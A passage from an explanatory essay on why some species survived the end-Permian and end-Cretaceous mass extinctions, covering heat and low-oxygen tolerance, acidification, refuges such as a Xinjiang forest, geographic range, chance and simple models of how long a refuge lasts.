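Suppose a species has an E₀ of 0.4 eV, about the average for living species, and the water warms from 15 to 25 °C. The exponent is (0.4 / 0.0000862) × (1/298 − 1/288), or about −0.54, so the warming multiplies Φ by 0.58. If the water also loses 30% of its oxygen, Φ falls to 0.58 × 0.7, or 0.41, of its original value.

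A typical species needs about 4.5 kPa of oxygen at rest at 15 °C. Its Φ would start at about 4.7 in well-oxygenated water, fall to 2.7 with the warming, and fall further to 1.9 with the loss of oxygen. If its critical value were 3, the warming alone would make the water uninhabitable for it. A sluggish species with a critical value of 1.5 could live through both changes.

### Simulating the extinction

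Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018), in *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, applied the index to the whole Permian ocean. They ran a climate model with the continents in their Permian positions, raised greenhouse gases in a single step, and kept them high for 3,000 years. The upper ocean warmed by more than 10 °C. The circulation that carries oxygen into the deep sea slowed by more than 80%, and the ocean lost about 76% of its oxygen. The share of the sea floor with practically no oxygen rose from about 0.1% to 40%.

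The researchers chose the greenhouse gas levels to reproduce the tropical temperatures recorded in fossils, so the agreement on temperature does not test the model. The simulated loss of oxygen is a better test, because it resulted from the warming and is consistent with uranium measurements in rocks from that time.

They then filled this ocean with simulated species, each with its own combination of A₀, E₀ and Φ_crit. The values for A₀ and E₀ came from 61 living animal species, and those for Φ_crit came from 26. (This version of the index leaves out body size.) Each simulated species lived wherever Φ was at least as high as its Φ_crit. About 95% of the combinations had some habitat in the Permian ocean, which suggests that modern traits are a reasonable stand-in for ancient ones.

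After the warming, a species with average traits lost more than 90% of its habitat in the top kilometre of the sea. The researchers counted a species as extinct once it had lost more than a set share of its habitat. Nobody knows what that share should be, so they tried values from 40% to 95%. The total number of extinctions depended on the value chosen, but losses were always heavier at high latitudes than in the tropics.

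Although the tropics became the hottest part of the sea, tropical species already lived in warm water with little oxygen. As the planet warmed, such water spread towards the poles, so many of these species gained new habitat as they lost their old one. Species that needed cool, oxygen-rich water had nowhere to go, because that kind of water disappeared.

The fossils show a similar pattern. Penn and colleagues estimated from a global database of fossil finds that about 65% of marine genera died out overall, and at least 75% outside the tropics. Starvation alone would instead have hit the tropics hardest, because primary production in the simulation fell by about 40%, mostly at low latitudes. Acidification is also a poor explanation for the pattern. The most corrosive water lies near the poles, so the species least able to cope with it would have lived in the tropics and had no escape as the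 whole ocean acidified.

The researchers also estimated how much of the extinction could be explained by heat and low oxygen. In the average region, 93% of fossil genera disappeared, though some of these survived elsewhere. The simulated loss was 67%, which is 72% of the observed loss, with a range of 53% to 92% after allowing for differences between regions. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the simulation measured the loss of species, which was probably higher in reality than the 93% loss of genera.

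The latitude pattern in the fossils is less certain than the reasoning behind it. *The great catastrophe*, a review of the proposed causes, calls the evidence from global fossil databases equivocal. The pattern's statistical significance may depend on how researchers treat genera that outlived the main extinction only briefly.

*Thermal and nutrient stress drove Permian–Triassic shallow marine extinctions* reports that changes in temperature and primary production, rather than oxygen, best explain the changes in species at Meishan in China, a well-studied site near the ancient equator. This fits Penn and colleagues' model, in which the tropical upper ocean lost little oxygen and warming did most of the damage there. Low latitudes also had the sharpest fall in primary production.

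### Why clams outlived brachiopods

The 2018 simulation could not explain why some kinds of animal suffered so much more than others. Of the 61 living species it included, 49 were fish or crustaceans from the group that includes crabs and shrimps. None was a brachiopod or a crinoid (sea lily, a relative of starfish), although both groups were among the main victims.

Marquez, Penn and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in physiological tolerance to global warming caused the Permian-Triassic transition*, compared how well living sea-floor animals tolerate heat and low oxygen. Some belong to groups that dominated the sea floor before the extinction, such as brachiopods and crinoids, and others to groups that dominated afterwards, such as clams, snails and sea urchins. ScienceAlert's *Earth's Biggest Mass Extinction Reveals Chilling Parallels to Today's World* reports that the comparison covered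 9 species from the older groups and 29 from the newer ones, with some measured for the study and others taken from earlier work. An early report of the project, Marquez, Penn and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Hypoxia Tolerance and Temperature Sensitivities*, describes chamber tests at five temperatures from 5 to 28 °C. The team also estimated tolerance from the temperatures and oxygen levels where species live in the wild, and got similar results.

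In cool water, the older groups can survive at rest with so little oxygen that a clam would suffocate. But their oxygen needs rise much faster than a clam's as the water warms, so they lose this advantage.

An animal that needs less oxygen than another in cool water can need more in warm water. Suppose, in a made-up example, that at 15 °C a resting brachiopod needs 2 kPa of oxygen and a resting clam needs 4 kPa, and that E₀ is 0.8 eV for the brachiopod and 0.2 eV for the clam. At 25 °C the brachiopod needs 5.9 kPa and the clam 5.2 kPa, so a test at 15 °C alone would wrongly suggest that the brachiopod was more likely to survive in warm, low-oxygen water.

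According to Stanford University's account of the work, the difference comes from how the animals are built. Brachiopods have little muscle and a slow metabolism, so they need little oxygen at first, but they can't do much to increase their supply. Clams, which dig and crawl, need more oxygen from the start, but their gills and muscles let them take in extra when their needs rise. The brachiopods' advantage also disappears when the animals are active, according to ScienceAlert.

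When Marquez and colleagues put these traits into simulations of the end-Permian warming, the older groups lost more habitat than the newer ones, consistent with their heavier losses in the fossil record. This is good evidence that tolerance helped determine which groups survived, though it includes only nine species from the older groups. Those nine also descend from survivors, which may have been hardier than the brachiopods that died out. If so, the real difference was larger than the measured one. But their temperature sensitivity could also have changed in either direction over the 250 million years since.

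Most brachiopods that survived the peak of the extinction belonged to families and orders that soon died out, according to *Taxonomic composition and environmental distribution of post-extinction rhynchonelliform brachiopod faunas* (2013). Genera with large populations beforehand were more likely to survive the peak, probably because a large population is more likely to include some unusually tolerant individuals.

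### The same few survivors everywhere

In the earliest Triassic, the same few genera of clams and snails turn up in seas all over the world. Al Aswad, Penn and colleagues (2025), in *Physiology and climate change explain unusually high similarity across marine communities*, measured this change and tried to explain it. They divided the globe into areas of equal size and calculated:

connectedness = (O − N) / (CN − N)

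N is the number of genera, C is the number of areas, and O is the number of areas each genus lives in, added up over all genera. The result is 0 if every genus lives in only one area and 1 if every genus lives in all of them. The value rose from 0.25 just before the extinction to 0.63 just after. With ten areas, that would mean the average genus went from living in about three areas to nearly seven.

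The loss of local genera explains only a small part of the rise in uniformity, and the survivors must also have spread. If the genera that died out were mostly local, the world would look more uniform even if no survivor had moved, so Al Aswad and colleagues looked at the surviving genera alone. Before the extinction, these were somewhat more widespread than the genera that died out. After it, they were much more widespread than they had been before.

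The researchers used the Metabolic Index and the same climate simulation to study where survivors could have gone, this time also giving each simulated species a lower temperature limit. Before the warming, cold water kept tropical species out of high latitudes. As the seas warmed, the surviving tropical species spread towards the poles, and the simulated communities became more alike, as the fossil ones did. The simulated communities were at first more alike than the fossil ones, but the two levels of similarity matched once the researchers assumed that only 40% of the species at a place leave fossils there.

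That 40% was chosen to fit, so the direction of the change is useful but its size is not. The match also shows that warming was enough to spread the survivors, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Clams may have spread partly because their competitors and predators had died. Still, we don't need to assume that the survivors were unusually good at colonising, because they already tolerated warm water with little oxygen, and most of the upper ocean had suddenly become like that.

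### How much acidification mattered

The volcanic carbon dioxide (CO₂) also dissolved in the sea and made it more acidic. Acidic water contains less carbonate, so animals need more energy to build chalky shells. CO₂ also builds up inside their bodies, a condition called hypercapnia, or CO₂ poisoning, which upsets their chemistry and reduces the oxygen their blood can carry. Sea animals are much more vulnerable to it than land animals, which normally have far more CO₂ in their body fluids.

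*Paleophysiology and end-Permian mass extinction* (Knoll, Bambach and colleagues, 2007) makes the best-known case that CO₂ determined which sea animals survived. The paper sorts genera by how much calcium carbonate skeleton the animals built and how well they could control the chemistry of the fluid the skeleton formed from.

| Skeleton | Examples | Genera before | Genera lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
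| Heavy and chalky, little chemical control | Corals, most brachiopods | 173 | 149 | 86% |
| Moderately chalky, better control | Clams, snails, some crustaceans | 229 | 123 | 54% |
| Little or no chalk | Worms, sharks and their relatives | 43 | 2 | 5% |

Knoll and colleagues thought heat, low oxygen and toxic sulfide killed animals too. But they argued that water without oxygen eventually kills nearly everything in it, so it can't explain why some groups did better than others. They also compared close relatives with and without skeletons, such as corals, which disappeared, and sea anemones, which survived.

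The comparison between anemones and corals is limited evidence because anemones rarely fossilise and a lineage counts as a survivor if one species lives. Anemones may therefore have lost nearly as many species as corals did. Foraminifera provide a better test because they leave plenty of fossils. Only two of 40 genera of fusulinids, which had massive chalky shells, lasted into the later part of the Early Triassic, whereas foraminifera that build shells by gluing grains together lost only four of 33 genera.

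Song, Wignall and colleagues (2014), in *Anoxia/high temperature double whammy during the Permian-Triassic marine crisis and its aftermath*, gave several reasons to doubt that acid was the main cause of the extinction. Heat could have killed corals and large foraminifera, which lived in shallow water and tolerated heat poorly. Ammonoids, the group that includes ammonites, suffered very heavy losses although they should have coped fairly well with acid. Radiolarians, which are drifting single-celled organisms, also suffered very heavy losses, although acid should have affected their silica skeletons much less than chalk.

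Researchers disagree even about some basic patterns. Matthew Clapham and Jonathan Payne also argued for acidification and CO₂ poisoning in 2011. According to Song and colleagues, Clapham and Payne found that animals with silica skeletons were more likely to survive and burrowing clams were more likely to die. The survival of animals with silica skeletons supports their case, but the clam deaths count against it, since burrowers are used to high CO₂. Knoll and colleagues had found that burrowing clams did better, losing four of 16 genera, while clams attached to the surface lost 22 of 42. With so few genera, chance could easily account for that difference.

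Foster, Ayzel and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning identifies ecological selectivity patterns across the end-Permian mass extinction*, tried to separate the effects of overlapping traits using fossils from South China. They trained a program to use a dozen characteristics of each genus to predict whether it died out. The genera at greatest risk had few species, lived only in deep water, stayed in one place or had silica skeletons. Skeletons of calcite, a chalky mineral, also raised the risk, but mattered less. They concluded that several stresses acted together, and listed acidification only as a potential one.

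Erik Sperling, the 2026 study's senior author, accepts in Stanford University's account of the work that acidification may have contributed to the extinction, but says it was nowhere near the most devastating factor. Marquez and colleagues add that heat combined with low oxygen is the only proposed cause shown to explain the extinction's severity, its geography and the kinds of animal that died.

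Al Aswad and colleagues point out that nobody has yet built a model of acidification comparable to the one for heat and low oxygen, so the two explanations have not been tested equally. The same animals also tend to be vulnerable to both. Brachiopods, for example, have heavy shells and oxygen needs that rise steeply with temperature. Extra CO₂ may also change how much oxygen an animal needs, though Payne and colleagues note that the few experiments on this have found effects in opposite directions. *Respiratory protein-driven selectivity during the Permian-Triassic mass extinction* proposes that the proteins animals use to carry oxygen also affected which groups survived.

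Heat and low oxygen were probably the main causes of death in the sea, with acidification adding to the losses among animals with heavy shells. Measuring E₀ in a wide range of living corals and anemones would help to show how much it added. If corals and anemones respond to warming in the same way, acidification would be the obvious explanation for the corals' heavier losses.

### Protection depends on the kill mechanism

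The kind of tolerance that helped animals survive changed even within the end-Permian extinction. Song and colleagues studied two pulses of extinction in South China, about 200,000 years apart, and compared them with the heat and oxygen limits of living animals reported in 141 papers. Ostracods, small crustaceans with hinged shells, tolerate heat extremely well but are very sensitive to low oxygen. In the first pulse, when the surface water heated up, they survived in the shallows and died out in deep water. In the second, low-oxygen water spread much more widely, and the shallow-water ostracods declined too. Clams and snails tolerate both stresses, and they were the only groups to thrive in large numbers afterwards.

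A slow metabolism should have helped an animal survive the darkness after the Chicxulub impact, because its food would have lasted longer. But in the end-Permian seas, the groups with slow metabolisms suffered most. Knoll and colleagues took this as evidence that starvation was not the main cause of death there, since hunger should have killed the animals with the greatest energy needs first.

Latitude also had opposite effects in different extinctions, at least in simulations. In Ying and colleagues' simulation of the end-Cretaceous darkness, plankton survived mostly at high latitudes, where they were used to dim light. In Penn and colleagues' simulation of the end-Permian, high-latitude species were the most likely to die out. Payne and colleagues describe a third extinction, about 443 million years ago, that came with global cooling. Its losses were concentrated at low latitudes, as expected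 if warm-water species had no warmer water to move to.

Groups with acid-sensitive shells suffered badly in the end-Permian extinction but did relatively well in the end-Cretaceous one. Either the asteroid impact acidified the sea too little or too briefly to harm them, or something else killed so many other animals that the acid made no visible difference.

A few traits may have helped in both extinctions. Among foraminifera on the sea floor, small ones survived better each time. Size didn't protect animals as consistently. Payne and colleagues report that the end-Cretaceous extinction removed larger fish more often than small ones but was not selective by size among clams and snails. *An unpredictable body size response to the Permo-Triassic climate crisis* (Foster, Prinoth and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent response among clams and their relatives in the end-Permian extinction.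 No trait in either record was safe in general, and a feature that protected a species well in one extinction could have doomed it in the other.

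## Places that stayed habitable, wide ranges and chance

Some species may have survived only because they lived where conditions stayed bearable. The deep sea is an obvious candidate for such a place after the Chicxulub impact, because heat from the sky could not reach it and its animals already lived in the dark.

### The deep sea after the impact

At the end of the Cretaceous, nearly all the foraminifera species that drifted in the open water died out. Thomas, in *How soon was food delivery to the sea floor restored*, reports no significant extinction among those on the deep-sea floor, although the mix of species changed for a time.

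This is puzzling because most of their food sinks from the sunlit water above, where production almost stopped in Ying and colleagues' simulation.

The puzzle was greater when many researchers thought that surface production had stayed low for millions of years, an idea known as the "Strangelove Ocean". The evidence came from carbon isotopes. Algae take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than the heavier carbon-13, and carry it down when they die and sink. Surface water is therefore normally richer in carbon-13 than deep water, and foraminifera record both values in their shells. After the impact the difference collapsed, as if almost nothing were sinking any more. Thomas thinks it unlikely that sea-floor foraminifera would have changed so little during a food shortage of several million years.

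In *Benthic foraminifera across the Cretaceous/Paleogene boundary in ODP Hole 198-1210A*, Alegret and Thomas (2009) found no sign of a severe food shortage in a Pacific drill core. They suggest that other algae replaced the lost chalky ones in less than 10,000 years. The sea-floor species may have changed because the new algae were a different kind of food, or because food began to arrive in irregular bursts.

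In Ying and colleagues' model the famine lasted only a few years, too short to show up in slow-forming mud. At a typical rate of about a centimetre in a thousand years, two years of famine would leave a layer 0.02 mm thick, which burrowing animals would then mix with centimetres of older and younger mud. The model also fits the sediment record fairly well. In the model, the amount of organic matter sinking from the surface after the extinction settled at 61% of its old level, close to an independent estimate of 50%. Ying and colleagues add that fires released carbon with little carbon-13, which would have reduced the isotope difference between surface and deep water even where algae were still sinking.

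A rapid recovery explains why the mud shows no collapse, but the foraminifera on the sea floor still had to live through the years when food was scarce. The model contains only plankton, so it can't show how they survived. The foraminifera may have eaten organic matter already in the mud, or the bacteria that lived on it. A single cell in cold water needs very little food, which also fits the finding that small foraminifera survived better on the sea floor.

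Morard, Hassenrück and colleagues (2022), in *Renewal of planktonic foraminifera diversity after the Cretaceous Paleogene mass extinction*, attribute the renewed diversity of drifting foraminifera to survivors from the sea floor that colonised the water above.

### Deep water in the end-Permian extinction

Cooling and warming have opposite effects on oxygen in deep water. After the impact, surface water became cold and dense enough to sink. In Ying and colleagues' model, the well-mixed upper layer of the ocean deepened to an average of 750 m within two years. Such mixing carries oxygen downward. The end-Permian warming weakened the mixing and left much of the sea floor almost without oxygen, so the deep sea should have been one of the worst places to live.

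Guillaume Guinot and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2013 that deep water had saved some sharks. Their evidence was six teeth from near Montpellier in southern France, each less than 2 mm long. *Ancient mini-sharks lived longer than thought* (2013) dates the teeth to about 135 million years ago. The team assigned them to three species of cladodontomorphs, an ancient group that palaeontologists thought had died out in the end-Permian extinction. The sharks were probably only about 20 cm long, according to Vergano (2013), in *Spiky-Headed Sharks Survived Mass Extinction, Surprising Scientists*. No one had found fossils of the group from the 115 million years or so in between. Guinot and colleagues inferred that it had retreated to deep water, where few of its fossils have been found. Much of the deep ocean had lost its oxygen, so Vergano adds that some isolated seas must have served as the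 refuge.

The teeth are weak evidence for this. At best, they show where the sharks lived more than 100 million years after the extinction. The rock they came from formed on the outer part of a continental shelf, although Guinot described it to Vergano as deep ocean floor. We would also expect a small, rare shark with tiny teeth to leave a long gap in the fossil record, wherever it lived.

It is also unclear whether sharks needed a special refuge. Several other old shark lineages crossed the same boundary. In Knoll and colleagues' table, animals with little or no chalky skeleton, including sharks, had very light losses.

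The teeth may not belong to the ancient group. One of the three species most resembles older sharks whose teeth have separate points that are round in cross-section, but in the French teeth a sharp cutting edge joins the points, as in many modern sharks. If the teeth came from early relatives of modern sharks, there was no 115-million-year gap to explain with a refuge.

Some biologists point instead to the animals that live in deep water today. *Colonization of the ocean floor by jawless vertebrates across three mass extinctions* suggests that the deep sea preserved ancient diversity, because several of the oldest surviving lineages of sharks and their relatives live there, including goblin sharks, frilled sharks and chimaeras. But a lineage that lives in deep water now may have survived the extinctions elsewhere. A family tree of chimaeras based on anatomy and DNA suggests that the living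 groups entered water deeper than 1,000 m only after the end-Cretaceous extinction, and so didn't survive it there.

Comparing deep-water sharks with shallow-water ones across the end-Cretaceous boundary would be a more direct test, but researchers don't agree on how many sharks died. *Global impact and selectivity of the Cretaceous-Paleogene mass extinction* (Guinot and Condamine, 2023) estimates that sharks, skates and rays declined by more than 62%. Astronomy's *The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was a bit selective* describes a later analysis, led by Swansea University, that puts the decline at 10%.

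### High latitudes

Latitude affected survival in both extinctions, but not in the same direction or for every kind of animal. Ying and colleagues cite fossil evidence that nannoplankton, tiny algae with chalky plates, had lower extinction rates at high latitudes after the impact, especially in the Southern Ocean. Drifting foraminifera may show the same pattern. This agrees with the model, in which polar plankton were already used to dim light. It is also evidence against acid as the main killer of the algae, because the simulated water was most acidic near the poles. Few data come from the far north, so the fossil pattern is mainly southern.

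Molluscs, the group that includes clams and ammonites, don't show this pattern. One possible reason is that a plankton type survives in the model as long as a few cells do, whereas a clam has to eat great numbers of them. A sea with only a few living algae could therefore have been a refuge for the algae while the animals that fed on them starved.

In the end-Permian seas, by contrast, species native to high latitudes probably had the heaviest losses, but those seas became a refuge for tropical survivors, which spread into them as the water warmed. On land, native species in the far south may have fared better, if the Sydney Basin's burrowing animals really did benefit from the milder climate there.

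### A forest in north-west China

The best-documented candidate for a land refuge in the end-Permian extinction is the Turpan-Hami Basin in Xinjiang, which then lay at about 45° north. Peng, Yang and colleagues (*Refugium amidst ruins*, 2025) collected 129 rock samples from one site there, 15 of which contained enough spores and pollen to compare. Club mosses, ferns and horsetails shed spores, while conifers and the extinct seed ferns shed pollen, so the proportions show roughly what vegetation grew nearby.

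| Time, relative to the extinction | Spores and pollen | Other fossils |
|---|---|---|
| About 160,000 to 59,000 years before | Mostly spores | *Turfanodon*, a plant-eating relative of *Lystrosaurus* |
| Just before and at the start | 71 to 93% pollen from conifers and seed ferns | 39 tree trunks, 37 of them conifers |
| Up to about 160,000 years after | 63% spores, with some conifer pollen | Horsetails, one rooted conifer trunk, *Lystrosaurus* and a predator |

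Pollen can wash out of older rocks and settle in younger ones, which would make a forest that had died out seem to have survived. Peng and colleagues have two good reasons to doubt that this happened. Many of the trunks still stand upright with roots running down into fossil soil, so they grew where they are now. The pollen is also all the same brownish-yellow, whereas grains from older rock would probably have darkened differently as they were buried and heated.

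The last sample lacks 55% of the spore and pollen species found lower down. But Peng and colleagues checked other Triassic rocks and found that only 39% of the missing species had disappeared permanently, or about 21% of the original total (0.55 × 0.39). They conclude that the vegetation survived largely intact and that animals moved in from elsewhere. Within 75,000 years of the extinction, the area again had plants, a plant-eater and a predator. They attribute this to a steady water supply. Rainfall had been about 1,000 mm a year. The climate became seasonally drier as the extinction began but was fairly moist again by the end.

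There is less evidence for the period after the extinction than for its start. The main marine extinction lasted from about 251.94 to 251.88 million years ago. By the team's best estimates, the 39 trunks grew between about 251.99 and 251.93 million years ago, so most or all of them may have been dead before the crisis was well under way. The later vegetation is known mainly from a bed of broken wood and horsetails and from a single pollen sample, in which the team could count only 140 grains instead of the usual 300. Peng and colleagues attribute the low count to the coarse sand and gravel in that part of the rock, which preserve pollen badly. That is plausible, but it means that a much thinner forest, or one that disappeared and grew back, could have left the same remains.

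The dates are uncertain. Peng and colleagues estimated them by interpolating between seven dated layers of volcanic ash. The 95% margins range from 160,000 to 650,000 years on one side and from 180,000 to 240,000 on the other. These margins are much wider than the 60,000 years of the extinction or the 75,000 years of the recovery. The order of the fossils is secure because higher layers are younger. The time between two neighbouring layers is probably also better known than the age of either, since both dates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. But the 75,000 years are counted from an extinction dated in marine rocks elsewhere, so that figure depends on the absolute ages.

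Even if the plants did survive, the basin may not have been unusual. If *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition* (Nowak, Schneebeli-Hermann and Kustatscher, 2019) is right, plants survived in many places, and their survival in the basin needs no special explanation. *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse* describes instead a crisis on land that began 750,000 years before the boundary and ended shortly after it.

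The most useful comparison is with Dalongkou, another well-studied site about 80 km away. Peng and colleagues report that club-moss spores of a kind often linked to disturbed ground became common in Xinjiang after the extinction but were scarce at their own site. A difference between neighbouring sites could distinguish a refuge from general survival if the rocks being compared are the same age, but that is in some doubt. *The tetrapod fauna of the upper Permian Naobaogou Formation of China* cites recent work that places the Permian–Triassic boundary at the base of the Guodikeng Formation, a set of rock layers in the region, whereas Peng and colleagues treat the lower part of that formation at Dalongkou as older than the extinction.

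NIGPAS, the Nanjing institute where Peng works, calls the find the first conclusive fossil evidence of such a refuge (*Discovery of a Terrestrial "Noah's Ark" During the End-Permian Mass Extinction*, 2025). The trunks are strong evidence that a forest stood there around the time the extinction began, but it is still unclear whether the forest lasted through the extinction.

### Shallow seas and fouled lakes

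In the end-Permian seas, a narrow band of shallow water may have been a better refuge than deeper water. In 2008, Beatty and colleagues described unusually varied burrows and trails in Early Triassic rocks from Canada. They proposed that waves kept the shallow sea floor oxygenated while the water farther out had little oxygen.

The water motion under a wave shrinks with depth by a factor of exp(−2πz/λ), where *z* is the depth and λ is the distance between wave crests. At a depth of half that distance, the motion is about 4% as strong as at the surface. Storm waves with crests 150 m apart can therefore stir the water to a depth of about 75 m, mixing in oxygen from the air. Oxygen reaches deeper water much more slowly.

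The shallowest water was also the warmest, so heat set the upper limit of this refuge. Near the equator, the habitable band between water that was too hot and water with too little oxygen may have been very thin or absent. It was thicker along cooler coasts, such as those of northern Canada. The burrows show that animals were active there, but researchers can rarely tell which species made them. Some of the animals may have been newcomers from the tropics, in which case the refuge did little to help the species already living there survive.

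Fresh water, which protected so many animals at the end of the Cretaceous, seems to have been a poor refuge in the end-Permian extinction. Mays and colleagues reported in 2021 that algae and bacteria multiplied in the lakes and rivers of Australia's Sydney Basin after the forests there collapsed. The algae reached concentrations like those of harmful blooms today, and the blooms recurred for hundreds of thousands of years. With no roots to hold the soil, rain could wash soil and nutrients into the water. Warmth, sunlight and extra carbon dioxide also helped the algae grow. When the algae decayed, they used up the oxygen in the water, and some bloom-forming bacteria also produce toxins.

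Runoff from dead forests entered rivers after both extinctions, with different results. After the impact, algae could not bloom in the dark, and cold water slowed decay and held more oxygen, so the dead leaves were useful food. In the warm, sunlit water of the earliest Triassic, the same kind of runoff helped poison the lakes.

### How much a wide range helped

If it is hard to predict which places will stay habitable, a species that lives in many places should be more likely to survive in at least one of them. Suppose local disasters strike independently, with a 20% chance of killing each region's population. A species in one region has a 20% chance of dying out, while a species in five regions has a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵). A global catastrophe weakens this protection. It raises the risk everywhere, and at 80% per region, even the species in five regions has a 33% chance of dying out. It also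 makes populations in different regions die together, and if a single cause kills all five or none, the species in five regions is no safer than the species in one.

Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, measured this in 6,562 genera of sea-floor animals from the past 485 million years. They measured a genus's range in each interval as the greatest distance between its fossil finds. To avoid mistaking a missing fossil for an extinction, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate survival by marking and recapturing animals. A genus is "marked" when it first appears in the fossil record and "recaptured" when it appears again in a later interval. The recapture rate shows how often genera that were still alive are missing from the record.

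They expressed the effect of range as a change in the log-odds of extinction:

log-odds = ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Here *q* is the probability that a genus dies out in an interval. Suppose a genus of average range has a 20% risk, and each standard deviation of extra range lowers the log-odds of extinction by 1. A genus with a range one standard deviation above average then has odds of about 0.09 instead of 0.25, and a risk of about 8%. If range had no effect, its risk would also be 20%.

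In ordinary times, a wide geographic range strongly reduced extinction risk in all five groups studied. In the five big mass extinctions taken together, it protected clams and snails less, and its effect was no longer statistically significant for trilobites or either of the two brachiopod groups.

A wide range may still have helped in the three groups where its effect seemed to vanish during mass extinctions, since a non-significant result does not rule out an effect. For these groups, the best-fitting statistical model was one in which range protected genera equally well in mass extinctions and in ordinary times. There may be too few data from mass extinctions to detect a difference. The evidence is firmest for clams and snails, for which a wide range still helped, but less than usual. Pooling five extinctions could also hide differences between them. Trilobites, for example, died out in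 the end-Permian extinction, so they provide no evidence of how much a wide range helped in the end-Cretaceous extinction 186 million years later.

The size of a species' range may also matter less than the variety of conditions within it. A clam that lived along a thousand kilometres of tropical coast had many populations, but they were all exposed to the same heat. A smaller range that ran from warm water into cool, or from shallow water into deep, would have been more likely to include somewhere the species could survive.

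### Two common mammals and the role of chance

Widespread mammals also seem to have been more likely to survive the impact than those confined to small areas, according to Nicholas Longrich in *Mammals hit harder than thought by end-Cretaceous extinction* (Joel, 2016). But he thinks luck played a part too. *Didelphodon* and the rodent-like *Mesodma* were both common and widespread in North America, yet only *Mesodma* survived.

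Luck may not be the reason *Mesodma* survived and *Didelphodon* died out, because the two animals also differed in size and diet. *Didelphodon* was a bone-crushing predator, so a shortage of prey could explain its extinction, while *Mesodma* was far smaller and ate other food. The pair does show that being common and widespread was not enough to save a mammal.

Chance must still have decided the fate of many species. If Longrich and colleagues' estimate is right, a typical North American mammal species had about a 7% chance of surviving. If two species had identical bodies, diets and ranges, and each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one survived would be 13.5%, and the probability that exactly one did would be 13.0%. So if one survived, the other would almost always be gone, even though neither had an advantage. When survival is this rare, the fact that one species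 survived and another didn't is very weak evidence that the survivor was fitter.

Researchers need many species on each side of the comparison to show that a trait or place helped species survive. Longrich's team found that different mammals came to dominate different parts of North America after the extinction. Chance differences in which species survived in each area could explain this, but so could differences in local climate and food.

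### Refuges that failed

The same problem affects the study of refuges. Palaeontologists usually start with a group that survived, ask where it was living, and then look at what was special about that place, such as moderate rainfall or isolation. This overlooks places with the same features where everything died.

Suppose there were 100 river basins before an extinction, and 90 of them had moderate rainfall. Forests survived in ten basins, nine of which had moderate rainfall. Someone who studied only those ten might conclude that moderate rainfall saved the forests, because 90% of the basins had it. But forests survived in 10% of the basins with moderate rainfall (nine of 90) and 10% of those without it (one of ten), so rainfall made no difference. To test the explanation for the Turpan-Hami forest, researchers would need to find other basins with a similar rainfall history and see how many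 lost their trees.

Failed refuges are also harder to recognise. If a population died out with all the others, nothing in the rock marks the place as a refuge. If it survived a few thousand years longer, its last fossils may look like those of ordinary victims, because dating is rarely precise enough to tell the two apart. Fossils form mainly where sediment collects, so a refuge in a lake basin is much more likely to be found than one on a mountainside, whether or not mountains were safer.

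Some refuges that probably failed are visible because their occupants lasted long enough to appear in the fossil record. In South Africa's Karoo Basin, all the surviving land vertebrates except *Lystrosaurus* soon disappeared from the area. Most of the surviving brachiopods also belonged to groups that soon died out. If the record had ended a little earlier, the places where these animals lived would have looked like successful refuges.

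## How long a refuge has to last

If a refuge protected the Karoo animals that disappeared about 160,000 years after the main extinction, it failed before conditions outside improved enough.

How long a refuge has to last depends on whether the pressure outside is brief, sustained or growing. Pressure here means any stress that can kill, such as heat, hunger or hunting. The heat from the sky after the Chicxulub impact was brief. The greenhouse heat of the Early Triassic was sustained, meaning that it rose to some level and stayed near it. The pressure from the present warming of the sea is still growing. What counts as brief depends on the organism. Two years of darkness is brief for a seed that can stay dormant for ten, but a shrew would starve within days.

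### When a refuge saves a species

A refuge saves a species if conditions inside stay tolerable, food and other supplies last, and the population stays large enough to keep breeding. All of this has to continue until the outside becomes habitable again, or indefinitely if it never does.

A refuge lasts only as long as it meets every essential need of its occupants. A sealed cave with food for ten years and air for one is a refuge for one year. Stored food can outlast a brief pressure, but under sustained pressure it eventually runs out, so food has to grow inside the refuge or keep arriving from outside.

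Small risks to a population also add up over time. Suppose a species survives in ten separate refuges. In each, there is a 1% chance per century that fire, disease or a run of bad years kills every individual, and no newcomers replace them. After 10,000 years, each population has a 37% chance of still being alive, and the chance that at least one is alive is 99%. After 50,000 years, these chances fall to 0.7% and 6%. The species would last much longer if individuals could travel between refuges and refill the empty ones, but the same routes could spread disease.

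### How much time extra tolerance gains

Suppose a pressure kills a species in the open once it reaches a level *L*, but a refuge keeps the species alive until the pressure outside reaches *k* times that level. If the pressure starts at *P*₀ and rises steadily by *r* each year, it reaches *L* after (*L* − *P*₀)/*r* years and *kL* after (*kL* − *P*₀)/*r* years. The refuge gains the difference:

time gained = (*k* − 1)*L* / *r*

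If the pressure instead doubles every *D* years, it reaches *L* after *D* × log₂(*L*/*P*₀) years and *kL* after *D* × log₂(*kL*/*P*₀) years. The difference is now:

time gained = *D* × log₂*k*

The table compares a steady pressure, assumed to rise by *L* every century, with one assumed to double every century.

| Tolerance inside the refuge (*k*) | Years gained if pressure rises steadily | Years gained if pressure doubles |
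|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 900 | 332 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 664 |
| 1,000 | 99,900 | 997 |

A refuge that can tolerate ten times as much of a hazard lasts roughly ten times as long if the hazard rises by a fixed amount each year. If the hazard instead keeps doubling, each tenfold increase in tolerance lets the refuge last another 3.3 doublings, however much it could already tolerate.

A pressure that never stops growing will exceed any fixed tolerance. But if it levels off below *kL*, conditions in the refuge can stay tolerable forever, so the level it reaches may matter more than how fast it rises.

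Many natural refuges reduce a pressure by a fixed amount rather than by a fixed proportion. For example, a bay might always be 1 °C cooler than the open sea. If the whole sea warms by 0.2 °C a decade, the bay reaches any given temperature 50 years after the open sea does.

These formulas are simplifications, because nothing in nature doubles forever and the same refuge has a different *k* for each danger. A deep cave protects its occupants well from heat but not at all from a disease they bring in with them.

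### Repeated heat in the Early Triassic

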